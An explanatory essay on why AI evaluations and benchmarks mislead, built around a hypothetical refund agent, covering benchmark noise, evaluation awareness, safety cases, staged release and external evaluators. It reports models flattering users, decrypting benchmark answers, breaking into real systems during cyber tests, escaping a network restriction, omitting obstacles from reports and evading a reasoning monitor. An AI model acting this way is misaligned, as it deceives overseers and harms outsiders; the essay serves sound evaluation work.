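Five repeats are too few to show firmly whether a score is stable. In one round of repeats, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed bands on 25% of 87 tasks. In another round, which covered 50 of those tasks, it changed bands on 46%. One of the 19 passes that cleared every check was a perfect score by Gemini 3.6 Flash that fell to zero in all five repeats. It counted as stable because the repeats agreed with one another. If Sediqin and colleagues had also required the repeats to match the original score, 18 passes would have remained.

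The exact percentages therefore depend on the counting rules, and the samples are too small to rank the agents. But on both benchmarks, most recorded passes failed at least one check, and a buyer who sees only the score cannot tell which ones.

### Good work that fails

Scoring errors can also hide an ability. Sediqin and colleagues could regrade 97 *Agents' Last Exam* tasks. Across the five agents, regrading changed 36 recorded passes to failures and 8 recorded failures to passes. Faults in the harness can do the same. While looking for leaks, the Princeton team found that its agent had failed every task with an Excel file because a software component was missing. In a test for dangerous abilities, a fault like that would make a model look safer than it is.

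Some of the refund agent's 56 failures with honest customers who look suspicious may come from similar errors. If the copied records left out a customer's change of address, the agent may have been right to refuse her a refund, and the shop should fix the test before it rewrites the agent's instructions.

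## Why behaviour in use can differ from behaviour in tests

Suppose the shop has repaired its test, so that no answers have leaked, the grader makes few mistakes and the sample is large enough. The score is then accurate for those tasks, that version of the agent and those conditions. The agent can still do worse with real customers because their requests differ from the test tasks, because the shop has changed something since the test, or because the model recognises a test and acts differently in it.

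### Two models that tie on benchmarks

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top. Epoch also gives models tasks from its own work and grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met that standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

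Two models that are good at different things can tie on one set of tasks and score very differently on another. Suppose model A handles 95% of simple refund requests correctly and 70% of disputed ones, while model B handles 85% and 80%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, both score 82.5%. In a shop where four requests in five are disputed, A gets 75% right and B gets 81%. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a similar pattern on Epoch's index, where GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 overall but trailed it 164 to 167 on software.

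Epoch's tasks also require things that many benchmarks leave out. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, held in October, in *The Epoch Brief*. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee, then had one attempt at each task with no human help. The tasks included designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research.

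*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. Astra limited the other models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. The paper gives this as an example of the gap between suggesting a research direction and carrying it out. A benchmark that supplied a finished experiment and tested only the analysis would not have revealed this mistake.

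Epoch's percentages give the share of items on a grading checklist that the work satisfied, not the share of tasks done successfully, and some items are much easier than others. The two leading models in October both averaged 65%, yet Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. A refund agent that greets the customer, finds the order, explains the policy and then pays the wrong person would also satisfy most of a checklist.

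Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try. The remaining tasks are still hard for models, so the scores understate how useful models are at Epoch.

The evidence for the 17-point gap is weak. The October round had 11 tasks in five areas, with one attempt per task, and Hong and colleagues don't say how many graders there were. If the November round was the same size, and Fable 5.2's lead varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% confidence interval, widened for such a small sample, would run from about 0 to 34 points. The gap could change a good deal if one grader was stricter than another about layout, or if a model did badly on two tasks by chance.

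A different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first on another set of professional tasks, although it did badly at software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. They chose fields where they expected the best models to be most valuable and left out others, such as real estate. The two results don't contradict each other. Buyers have to ask which set of tasks is more like their own work, and most will find that neither set is.

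### Work that is hard to grade

Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can grade, and models may be strongest on these tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, had a time horizon of about one hour, and many tasks in METR's randomised trial took about that long, yet the software developers in the trial were slower when they had AI tools. METR suspected that this was partly because passing automatic tests differs from producing useful work. To investigate, its *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scores with human review on 18 tasks from two of the trial's software projects.

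Other explanations are possible. A time horizon describes a model working alone, while the trial measured people working with a model, and a person can lose time reading and correcting suggestions even when many of them are good. The puzzle doesn't prove that automatic grading is at fault, though METR's later review by project maintainers also suggests that it is.

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model exceeded most of the company's thresholds on short research tasks. But none of the 16 employees Anthropic surveyed believed that it could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher or engineer there, with the harnesses available then or expected soon. Anthropic relied mainly on such judgements when it decided that the model had not reached its threshold for automating research. Sixteen opinions from inside the company are weak evidence, but the short tasks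 could not have shown whether the model could do the job, because the job also involves long projects and working with other people.

### Testing one system and releasing another

Testers sometimes knowingly run a different system from the one customers get. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares how often several companies' models cause unintended harm while operating a computer. To make the comparison fair, OpenAI ran all the models in the same generic harness. It also left out two protections its customers normally have, an automatic review of the agent's actions and a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation.

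That is a sensible way to compare models, and OpenAI reports that its model did even better with the extra protections. But the comparison doesn't give any product's failure rate. A shop choosing an agent needs to know how often the complete product fails, and a rival's model might gain more from its own protections than GPT-6 Astra does.

Changing the harness can also affect results more than changing the model. On one of Anthropic's research tests, an experimental harness more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's performance compared with the standard one. Evaluators who used only the standard harness would badly underestimate what a customer could do with a better one.

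Some products contain more than one model. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as a fallback, and the system handed 2% of the test's tasks to the older model. Anthropic puts the figure in ordinary use at fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The effect on an average score is small. If Fable 5 succeeded on 90% of tasks and Opus 4.8 on 70%, raising the older model's share from 2% to 5% would lower the overall rate from 89.6% to 89.0%. But the average could mislead a company whose requests nearly all went to the fallback, because that company would in effect be using Opus 4.8.

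### An update that users liked

Developers also change a product after its release. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

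OpenAI ran its standard sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an *A/B test*, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to look for, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI decided to rely on the results from the test questions and the A/B test. It finished releasing the update on April 25, changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 to reduce the damage, and began restoring the old version the next day.

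One change in the update was to reward the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and OpenAI's A/B tests also measure thumbs-up ratings. A model trained to win approval will score well on those ratings even if its answers have become worse. The shop would make the same mistake if it judged its refund agent by customer satisfaction, since an agent that paid every claim would get excellent ratings.

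OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. Even if developers test each part of an update separately, they still need to test the finished version, including behaviour that none of the parts was meant to affect.

OpenAI has since committed to holding back a release because of qualitative concerns, even when the measurements look good. That seems right for this case, although some tester will be uneasy about almost any release. Testers can make a vague concern more useful by turning it into a measurement. OpenAI's testers could have written fifty messages from people with obviously bad plans and counted how often the old and new versions endorsed the plans.

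### Faults that only some customers met

A model's answers can also get worse when the model itself has not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the company's servers in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally made the software pick tokens that rarely belong in the text, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. The third was in a shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

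The routing fault began on August 5 and affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. An ordinary evaluation has almost no chance of detecting a fault that rare. If the model fails on 10% of tasks normally and on 30% of those sent to the wrong server, the fault raises the overall failure rate from 10% to 10.16%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a tester would need to run more than 550,000 independent tasks before the fault began and as many after.

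On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic made the fault much more common. In the worst hour, the fault affected 16% of requests. At that level, the failure rate in the same example would be 13.2%, and about 1,600 tasks on each side would be enough to detect the increase, provided the tester's requests passed through the same servers as the customers'.

The fault also affected users unevenly, which the average did not show. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's later messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misdirected, whereas on Google's cloud service the fault affected fewer than one request in 200,000. Some users therefore complained of a much worse model while others noticed nothing.

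Anthropic gives further reasons why its evaluations missed the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token partway through a task may not change the final result. The evaluations were also noisy, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company said it would develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the systems its customers use. Continuous testing on those systems matters more for the routing fault, because even a very sensitive test can't detect that fault on a server that works correctly.

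### The same model in a worse product

In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude Code had become worse. This time the servers were working, and customers who used the model directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change to the product | In effect | How it got through |
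|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Tests showed slightly worse results, which Anthropic accepted in return for shorter waits |
| Old reasoning deleted when a user returned after an hour | March 26 to April 10 | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, but only in sessions that had been idle |
| An instruction to keep messages short | April 16 to April 20 | Several weeks of tests found no loss of quality |

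A benchmark run through the programming interface would have given the same score before and after all three changes.

The bug with the deleted reasoning shows how a test can leave out an ordinary part of use. People go to lunch and come back to a half-finished task, but an automated test normally runs from start to finish without an hour's pause. The change that caused the bug had passed human and automated review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Many of the staff were using a different build from the public one, and the company now wants more of them to use the public version.

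After the complaints, Anthropic tried removing individual lines of the instructions and ran a broader set of evaluations. In one of these, the request for brevity caused a 3% drop. The drop appeared with both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, which made it less likely to be luck, even though it was on only one of several evaluations. Reversing the change also had little downside. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's instructions.

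The lower reasoning effort is a different case, because the tests had detected the loss and measured it correctly. Anthropic judged that most people would prefer a slightly weaker agent that answered sooner, but users disagreed. The tests couldn't measure how much the loss mattered to them.

### How testers find out whether a model has noticed

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. A tester can look for it by searching the model's reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test" and reporting the share of transcripts that contain one. This takes little effort, but the share can be too low, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or too high, if the search counts a programming agent's remarks about the tests in its code.

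Testers can also show the model transcripts from both tests and real use and ask how likely each is to come from a test. The usual score is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen real one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. A high score means that the model can tell tests from real use when asked, but it may not do so unprompted while working on a task such as a refund.

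A more direct method is to examine and change the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes between reading a text and writing the next token. Testers compare this activity on texts that suggest a test and texts that suggest real use, and look for a pattern that distinguishes the two. They then suppress that pattern while the model repeats the test. If the model behaves worse than before, its recognition of the test was probably improving its behaviour.

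Anthropic suppressed such patterns in Claude Opus 4.6 and repeated several tests, including automated audits of its behaviour, tests for deception and sycophancy, and a test of biology knowledge. The biology test could help reveal whether a model hides dangerous knowledge when it recognises a test, because suppressing that recognition might then raise its score. Anthropic also tried to estimate how much of the model's awareness of being tested did not appear in its written output.

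Suppressing a pattern in a model's internal activity can make the model perform worse for reasons unrelated to tests. A careful tester therefore also suppresses an unrelated pattern of the same strength. If this makes the model worse by the same amount, the first result is not evidence about evaluation awareness.

### Whether noticing changes anything

A model's remark that it is in a test doesn't show that it would have acted differently in real use. Similarly, an employee who spots a mystery shopper may serve her exactly as they serve everyone else. To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, evaluators have to compare how it behaves with and without that recognition.

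Sorting the transcripts by whether the agent suspected a test isn't enough to show that suspicion changes its behaviour. Suppose the shop tests the agent on 1,000 crude frauds and 1,000 subtle ones. The agent suspects a test in 60% of the crude cases and 10% of the subtle ones. It wrongly pays 1% of the crude frauds and 8% of the subtle ones, and suspecting a test changes neither rate. It makes 14 mistakes in the 700 cases where it suspects a test, or 2%, and 76 in the other 1,300, or 5.8%. The error rate is almost three times as high when the agent doesn't suspect a test, but only because crude frauds are both easier to refuse and easier to recognise as invented.

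A better experiment keeps the task the same and changes only the clues that the agent is being tested. The shop could give the agent the same fraudulent request twice, once from "Test Customer 7" with an order number of 00001 and once with details copied from an ordinary account. If the error rates match over many such pairs, those clues don't affect how often the agent makes mistakes, though other clues might.

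When an agent behaves differently because it recognises a test, the effect on its score can be large. Suppose the agent breaks the refund policy on 5% of the requests it believes are real and on none of those it believes are tests. If it suspects a test in 80% of test attempts but in only 10% of real requests, the shop will measure a violation rate of 1% in testing, while the rate in real use will be 4.5%.

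The change can also go the other way. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp and so decrypted the answers, which would make no sense in an ordinary search.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) addresses this problem for the same model, because its conclusion that the risk of sabotage was very low depended partly on the model's behaviour in tests. Anthropic also argues that the model was not reliable enough at complex tasks to undermine the assessment, and that the model's similarity to earlier ones makes a sudden change between testing and use less likely, so its case does not rest on evaluation awareness being rare.

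These arguments are reasonable, but they will not hold indefinitely. A model's unreliability is a reason to trust its tests only while the model remains unreliable, and newer models are much more consistent. Similarity to earlier models is most reassuring when people have watched those models closely in real use. Anthropic acknowledges that it knows less about how other organisations use its models than about how it uses them itself.

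### When a test isn't a test

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outsiders' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

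The people running the test had written that it was a simulation, so the models had a reason to believe it. The incidents are therefore poor evidence that the models would attack a company in ordinary use, but better evidence of how they weigh a written description against signs that it is false. The models should have stopped when they met such signs, but they continued.

The same weakness could matter after release. The refund agent might take a customer's odd name and round order total as signs that the shop was testing it, and approve a real 900-dollar refund to see what happened. An agent that is careful only when it judges the consequences to be real will sometimes be careless with real customers, because it will sometimes judge wrongly. Testers should therefore check how a system behaves when it judges that nothing is at stake, and they should isolate the test so that an error in the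 instructions can't harm anyone.

### Tests built from real conversations

Building the test from real use can narrow all these gaps. In December 2025, OpenAI described such tests, which it calls production evaluations. The shop could make its own from last month's conversations. It would remove names and addresses, cut each conversation off just before one of the old agent's replies, have the new agent reply instead, and grade the new reply.

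Such a test starts with the right mix of requests, including the spelling mistakes and the lunch breaks. It also contains fewer clues that it is a test, because real customers wrote the messages. Some clues remain, such as an order that the shop has since refunded, so the shop needs to restore its records as they were when the customers wrote.

The method works best for testing a single reply. The customer wrote the later messages in response to the old agent, so, as with any fixed script, they may not fit what the new agent writes. To test a whole conversation, the shop has to go back to simulated customers or try the agent with a few real customers.

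Anthropic did the latter with Claude Opus 4.6, drawing on use by its own staff and on an outside pilot whose participants had agreed to let the company study their conversations. A pilot lets conversations develop naturally, but people who volunteer for one may be more skilled or more patient than the average customer. Mistakes in a pilot also affect real people, so the shop would want an employee to approve each refund before it was paid.

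To check how well its replayed conversations predict real use, the shop can record the predicted error rate before release and grade a random sample of real requests afterwards. If the predicted rate is 2% and the shop finds 3%, the error rate is 50% higher than predicted. The result of one comparison could be luck, but after several releases the shop will know how far off its predictions usually are and can allow for that next time.

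Evaluators who test a model on real conversations still have to decide what to grade. If OpenAI had replayed a million real conversations before it updated GPT-4o but graded the replies only by whether users would like them, it would still have missed the sycophancy.

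## What counts as enough evidence for release

Even a shop that replays real conversations can't be sure how its agent will treat customers, so someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. That depends on how much harm a failure would do, how many requests the agent will handle, and whether an employee checks its decisions before any money is transferred.

### Evidence in proportion to harm

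A simple formula combines these quantities:

expected loss = requests × failure rate × share of failures that nobody catches × cost of a failure

Suppose the shop can afford to lose 800 dollars a month to harmful decisions. Dividing 800 by the other quantities gives the highest failure rate it can accept. The rule of three, which puts an upper limit of 3/n on the failure rate after n trials without a failure, then gives the number of trials needed.

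| Use of the agent | Requests a month | Failures nobody catches | Cost of a failure | Acceptable failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee checks every decision | 10,000 | 5% | $80 | 2% | 150 |
| No check | 10,000 | 100% | $80 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| No check, 1% of customers | 100 | 100% | $80 | 10% | 30 |
| No check, expensive goods | 10,000 | 100% | $2,000 | 0.004% | 75,000 |

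The same agent needs 30 trials without a failure for one use and 75,000 for another, so calling it "reliable enough" means little without a description of the use. Researchers at Princeton University recommend that testers who claim an agent is reliable also state whether a person will stay involved or the agent will act alone.

Reducing the possible harm is often easier than collecting more evidence. If the shop with expensive goods lets the agent pay at most 200 dollars on its own, the number of trials needed falls from 75,000 to 7,500.

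The formula is a poor guide when a single failure would be a disaster. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in one incident. Nobody could run enough trials to show that such an event is rare enough. Developers can argue instead that a model lacks the ability to cause the harm, or that safeguards would stop it.

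The argument that a model is too weak to do serious harm fails as models improve. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards even during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's case for releasing it therefore had to depend on the safeguards.

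### The parts of a safety case

A developer can set out its reasons for release in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from older safety-critical industries.

A safety case needs a claim, some evidence, an argument that connects them, and an account of the remaining doubts. A test report often leaves out the argument. For example, the refund agent's 97.8% is evidence about requests from the past three months, but the shop's claim is about next month's. In its argument, the shop has to explain why the two sets of requests will be similar, and the doubts should include reasons why they might not be.

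Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, offers three questions that a reader can ask of any such document, even without training in statistics: what exactly is the claim, what did the developer test, and what evidence shows that the claim follows from the test?

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to write safety cases and consider using them to check compliance with future rules. Two years later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before a developer continues any large reinforcement-learning run, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration, acknowledging that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.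 A safety case for a refund agent is much easier to write, since the agent does one job and the shop can list most of the ways it could cause harm.

### A safety case for the refund agent

The shop claims that this version of the agent, without an employee checking its decisions, makes fewer than one harmful decision in 1,000 requests. A harmful decision means paying a fraudulent claim, sending money to the wrong person or revealing a customer's details to a stranger. The shop reports wrongful refusals separately, because an employee can reverse them when the customer complains.

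The main evidence is one attempt at each of 3,000 real requests, drawn at random, that the team did not use while improving the agent. If none of the attempts ends in harm, the upper limit on the failure rate is just under 0.1%. This test is the only part of the case that directly supports the number in the claim.

Requiring a perfect record, however, can reject a good agent. In the shop's earlier test, the agent paid 4% of fraudulent claims, and one request in 200 is fraudulent. It therefore makes this harmful mistake about once in 5,000 requests, which is well within the reliability claim. Even if it does no other harm, it has only a 55% chance of getting through 3,000 requests without a failure. A good agent is more likely to pass a larger test that allows one or two failures. The same agent passes 75% of the time if the plan allows one failure in about 4,740 requests, and 87% of the time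 if it allows two in about 6,300. Under all three plans, an agent that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 5% chance of passing.

The shop has to choose its plan before the test. If it starts with 3,000 trials and extends the test only after seeing a failure, an agent that fails once in 1,000 has nearly an 8% chance of passing.

The random sample also may not reflect how much fraud the agent will face. It contains only about 15 fraudulent requests, matching the share the shop received while employees made the decisions. Thieves may send more requests once they learn that nobody checks the refunds. If fraud rises from 0.5% to 5% of requests and the agent still pays 4% of the fraudulent ones, one in 500 decisions would be harmful, and the claim would be false even though the agent hadn't changed.

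Next, to test whether the agent's good decisions depend on particular phrases, the shop has a model reword 500 of the requests in two ways each, and an employee checks that each new version asks for the same thing. These 1,000 attempts don't count towards the 3,000, because they resemble requests already in the test and no customer wrote them. The shop can decide in advance that if the agent makes a harmful decision on any reworded request, it will delay the release until it finds the cause. Even if the agent passes, a thief may try fifty other wordings and find one that works.

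Auditing the grader tests whether the trials it passes are really clean. Planting 100 known harmful decisions among the transcripts is a better audit than reading a random 300 of the passes. Even if all 300 were harmless, up to 1% of the passes could be harmful, ten times the rate the shop wants to rule out. If the grader catches 95 of the 100 planted decisions, the 95% lower limit on its detection rate is about 90%, and the shop needs about 3,340 clean trials instead of 3,000. Since the limit on the grader and the limit on the agent could each be wrong, the confidence in the combined result is at least 90%, not 95%. Employees can plant only the kinds of mistake they have thought of, so the grader may still miss others.

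### Release to one customer in a hundred

The shop then lets the agent serve 1% of its customers, or about 100 requests a month. This adds little statistical evidence, because reaching 3,000 requests would take two and a half years. But it limits the damage if the rest of the case is wrong. An agent that harmed one customer in ten would make about 10 harmful decisions in the month instead of 1,000.

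The small release can also reveal faults in parts of the system that the test had to imitate, such as the payment service. An employee can read all 100 decisions at three or four a day. She shouldn't wait for complaints, because a thief won't report a refund he wasn't owed and the victim may not look at her card statement for weeks.

Before the release, the shop needs to write a rule for when to stop the agent, such as switching it off at the first harmful decision. If the true rate of harmful decisions is 1%, there is a 63% chance that the agent will be switched off within the month. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance is under 10%. A month without a harmful decision is therefore good evidence against a gross fault, but weak evidence for the shop's claim.

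Lesser mistakes need a different rule, because the agent gets about two in every hundred ordinary decisions wrong even when it works as tested. The shop could stop if employees find eight or more such mistakes in the first hundred decisions. An agent with its usual error rate of 2.2% would trigger this rule about once in 500 months, while one whose error rate had risen to 10% would trigger it 79% of the time. After a good month, the shop can move to 10% of customers, who make 1,000 requests a month.

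Finally, the case for release applies only to the version tested. If the shop changes the model, payment tool or refund policy, it needs to repeat the whole test on new requests. Repeating all 3,000 trials would be excessive for a small edit, such as a new greeting, so the shop can use a shorter fixed test for those. Several edits that are harmless individually could still do damage together, as may have happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

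Testing many versions gives a bad system more chances to pass, as repeating a run does. If the shop tries ten versions that each fail once in 1,000 requests, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass the test without a failure. The safety case for the version that passed should therefore list the ones that failed.

Developers of general-purpose models also test updates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers an October update to those models, includes new results on areas such as prompt injection (instructions hidden in what a model reads) and cases that users had flagged. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) want governments to make such testing continuous. They argue that American public law, including the rules on procurement and performance measurement, already authorizes agencies to do so.

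### What OpenAI and Anthropic do before release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how a model moves from research to use by the company's staff and then to the public. The model has to pass a safety review before each move, and the review covers the safeguards as well as the model, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

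Before staff can use a model outside its isolated research environment, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around restrictions and replays records from Codex, the company's programming agent, to see how the new model would behave. Staff use then serves a similar purpose to the shop's 1% of customers. However, OpenAI's employees are not a random sample of the public, and a model with access to the company's code and internal messages could do a lot of damage there. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and reviews the monitoring alerts from staff use. Outsiders also test its most capable models.

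These steps specify the kinds of evidence OpenAI collects but not how many attempts a test needs or how much uncertainty a result can have. The *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't set a minimum number of trials or require confidence intervals either. Under it, OpenAI sets score levels in advance to indicate when a model may have reached a new level of danger, adds safety margins, and then makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence.

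The shop could copy two of OpenAI's practices. First, OpenAI treats the result of a single attempt to draw out a dangerous ability as a lower limit on what the model can do, and it has sometimes assumed that a model had crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. Second, it records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. For the refund agent, a sharp rise in fraud would be such a condition.

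Monitoring is useful only if somebody acts on it. On September 20, 2026, a research model at OpenAI exploited a gap in its network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the job. In that time, the refund agent would handle about 35 requests, and a product with a million uses a day would handle more than 100,000. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an order. Someone still has to give the order, so the shop should decide in advance who can switch off the agent without asking anyone.

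Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI withheld Astra 6.1 in September because the model had not met safety standards in internal tests, even though the company was about to hold its annual developer conference.

Less than two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with several doubts on record. According to the company's own account of its tests, which the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, was more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports, and in some tests was better at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning. OpenAI responded with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. The model scored about the same as its predecessor on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. Mowshowitz considers this a step backwards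 because he expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these findings, but a safety case would have to explain why they don't defeat its claim. If a model can tell when it is being tested and can sometimes hide its intentions from a monitor, good behaviour in tests and a lack of alerts from the monitor are both weaker evidence of safety. The argument for release then depends more on limits that work whatever the model intends, such as restricting which systems it can reach.

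Anthropic has come closer to making a full case. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes its commitment to write an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. The commitment states what the argument must show but not how much evidence it needs. In its 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave several separate arguments that the risk of sabotage was very low. Using several arguments is stronger than relying on one test, provided they don't share a weakness. For example, if the model recognised that it was being tested and changed its behaviour, tests of its honesty and tests of its ability to sabotage would both give misleading results.

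### What the European code asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, makers of the most capable models should have independent outsiders evaluate those models, with exceptions such as a model similarly safe to one already assessed. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) criticise the code for not specifying what "appropriate" access for these evaluators means in practice. They add that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time.

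OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to comply with this code. To judge whether a model has reached a danger threshold, OpenAI considers evidence that includes expert consultations and outside evaluations. But it says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts, and it doesn't commit to an outside evaluation of every model. The framework is a public summary of a fuller document, which may contain firmer commitments. The framework also sets no number of repeated trials and doesn't call for confidence intervals, so OpenAI evidently reads the code as leaving such details to the developer.

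OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update its report on each of its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable one is due within a month. It will also update a report if a serious incident, or a change in how OpenAI's systems use the model, undermines the original case. A fixed review date is useful because some changes happen gradually. The refund shop's fraud rate might rise slightly each week without any incident to prompt someone to reopen the safety case.

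### Who should judge the case

A developer that writes its own safety case has a commercial reason to find it convincing, and outsiders lack the information to check it easily. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with disclosing that their research models had compromised other organisations' systems, but observes that nobody outside those companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations after OpenAI's incident.

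Most outside testing used to take place shortly before release, on the final version of a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. Some of the worst harm could happen while a company is still using a model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and a tester who sees only the model can't assess those. Apollo therefore wants *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with the same access as its employees.

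In an earlier post, Apollo Research (2026) gave evaluation awareness as another reason for deeper access. Outsiders who can see only a model's answers may be unable to tell whether it is behaving well because it recognises a test, so they also need access to its internal activity. Apollo hopes to do embedded evaluations and would benefit from this policy, but its objections to late testing are sound regardless of who does the evaluations.

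Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same in September 2026. In November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce as its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under protocols that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot gives them less access than Altman promised.

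Even complete access would only be a start, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. Suppose the refund shop gives an auditor complete access for a week, and she reads the transcripts of 50 randomly chosen requests and finds no harmful decisions. Despite her access, this result only puts an upper limit of 5.8% on the failure rate, nearly 60 times the rate the shop claims.

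Her access would be more valuable if she used it to test the weak points of the case. She could look for test runs that the shop discarded, plant mistakes to see whether the grader finds them, and compare the tested version with the one on the website. Her report should therefore begin with the claim she examined and the result that would have refuted it.

An auditor who writes her own test tasks needs to keep them from the developer, which might otherwise train on them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that secrecy matters to both sides, since the developer has trade secrets and the evaluator has unpublished tests.

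The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including researchers and heads of organisations, calls for evaluators that no frontier AI company owns or governs, that have no other significant business with such companies, and whose pay doesn't depend on what they find. It also calls for each company to admit several evaluator organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree. This last condition is valuable because a company that hires only one evaluator can choose the most lenient.

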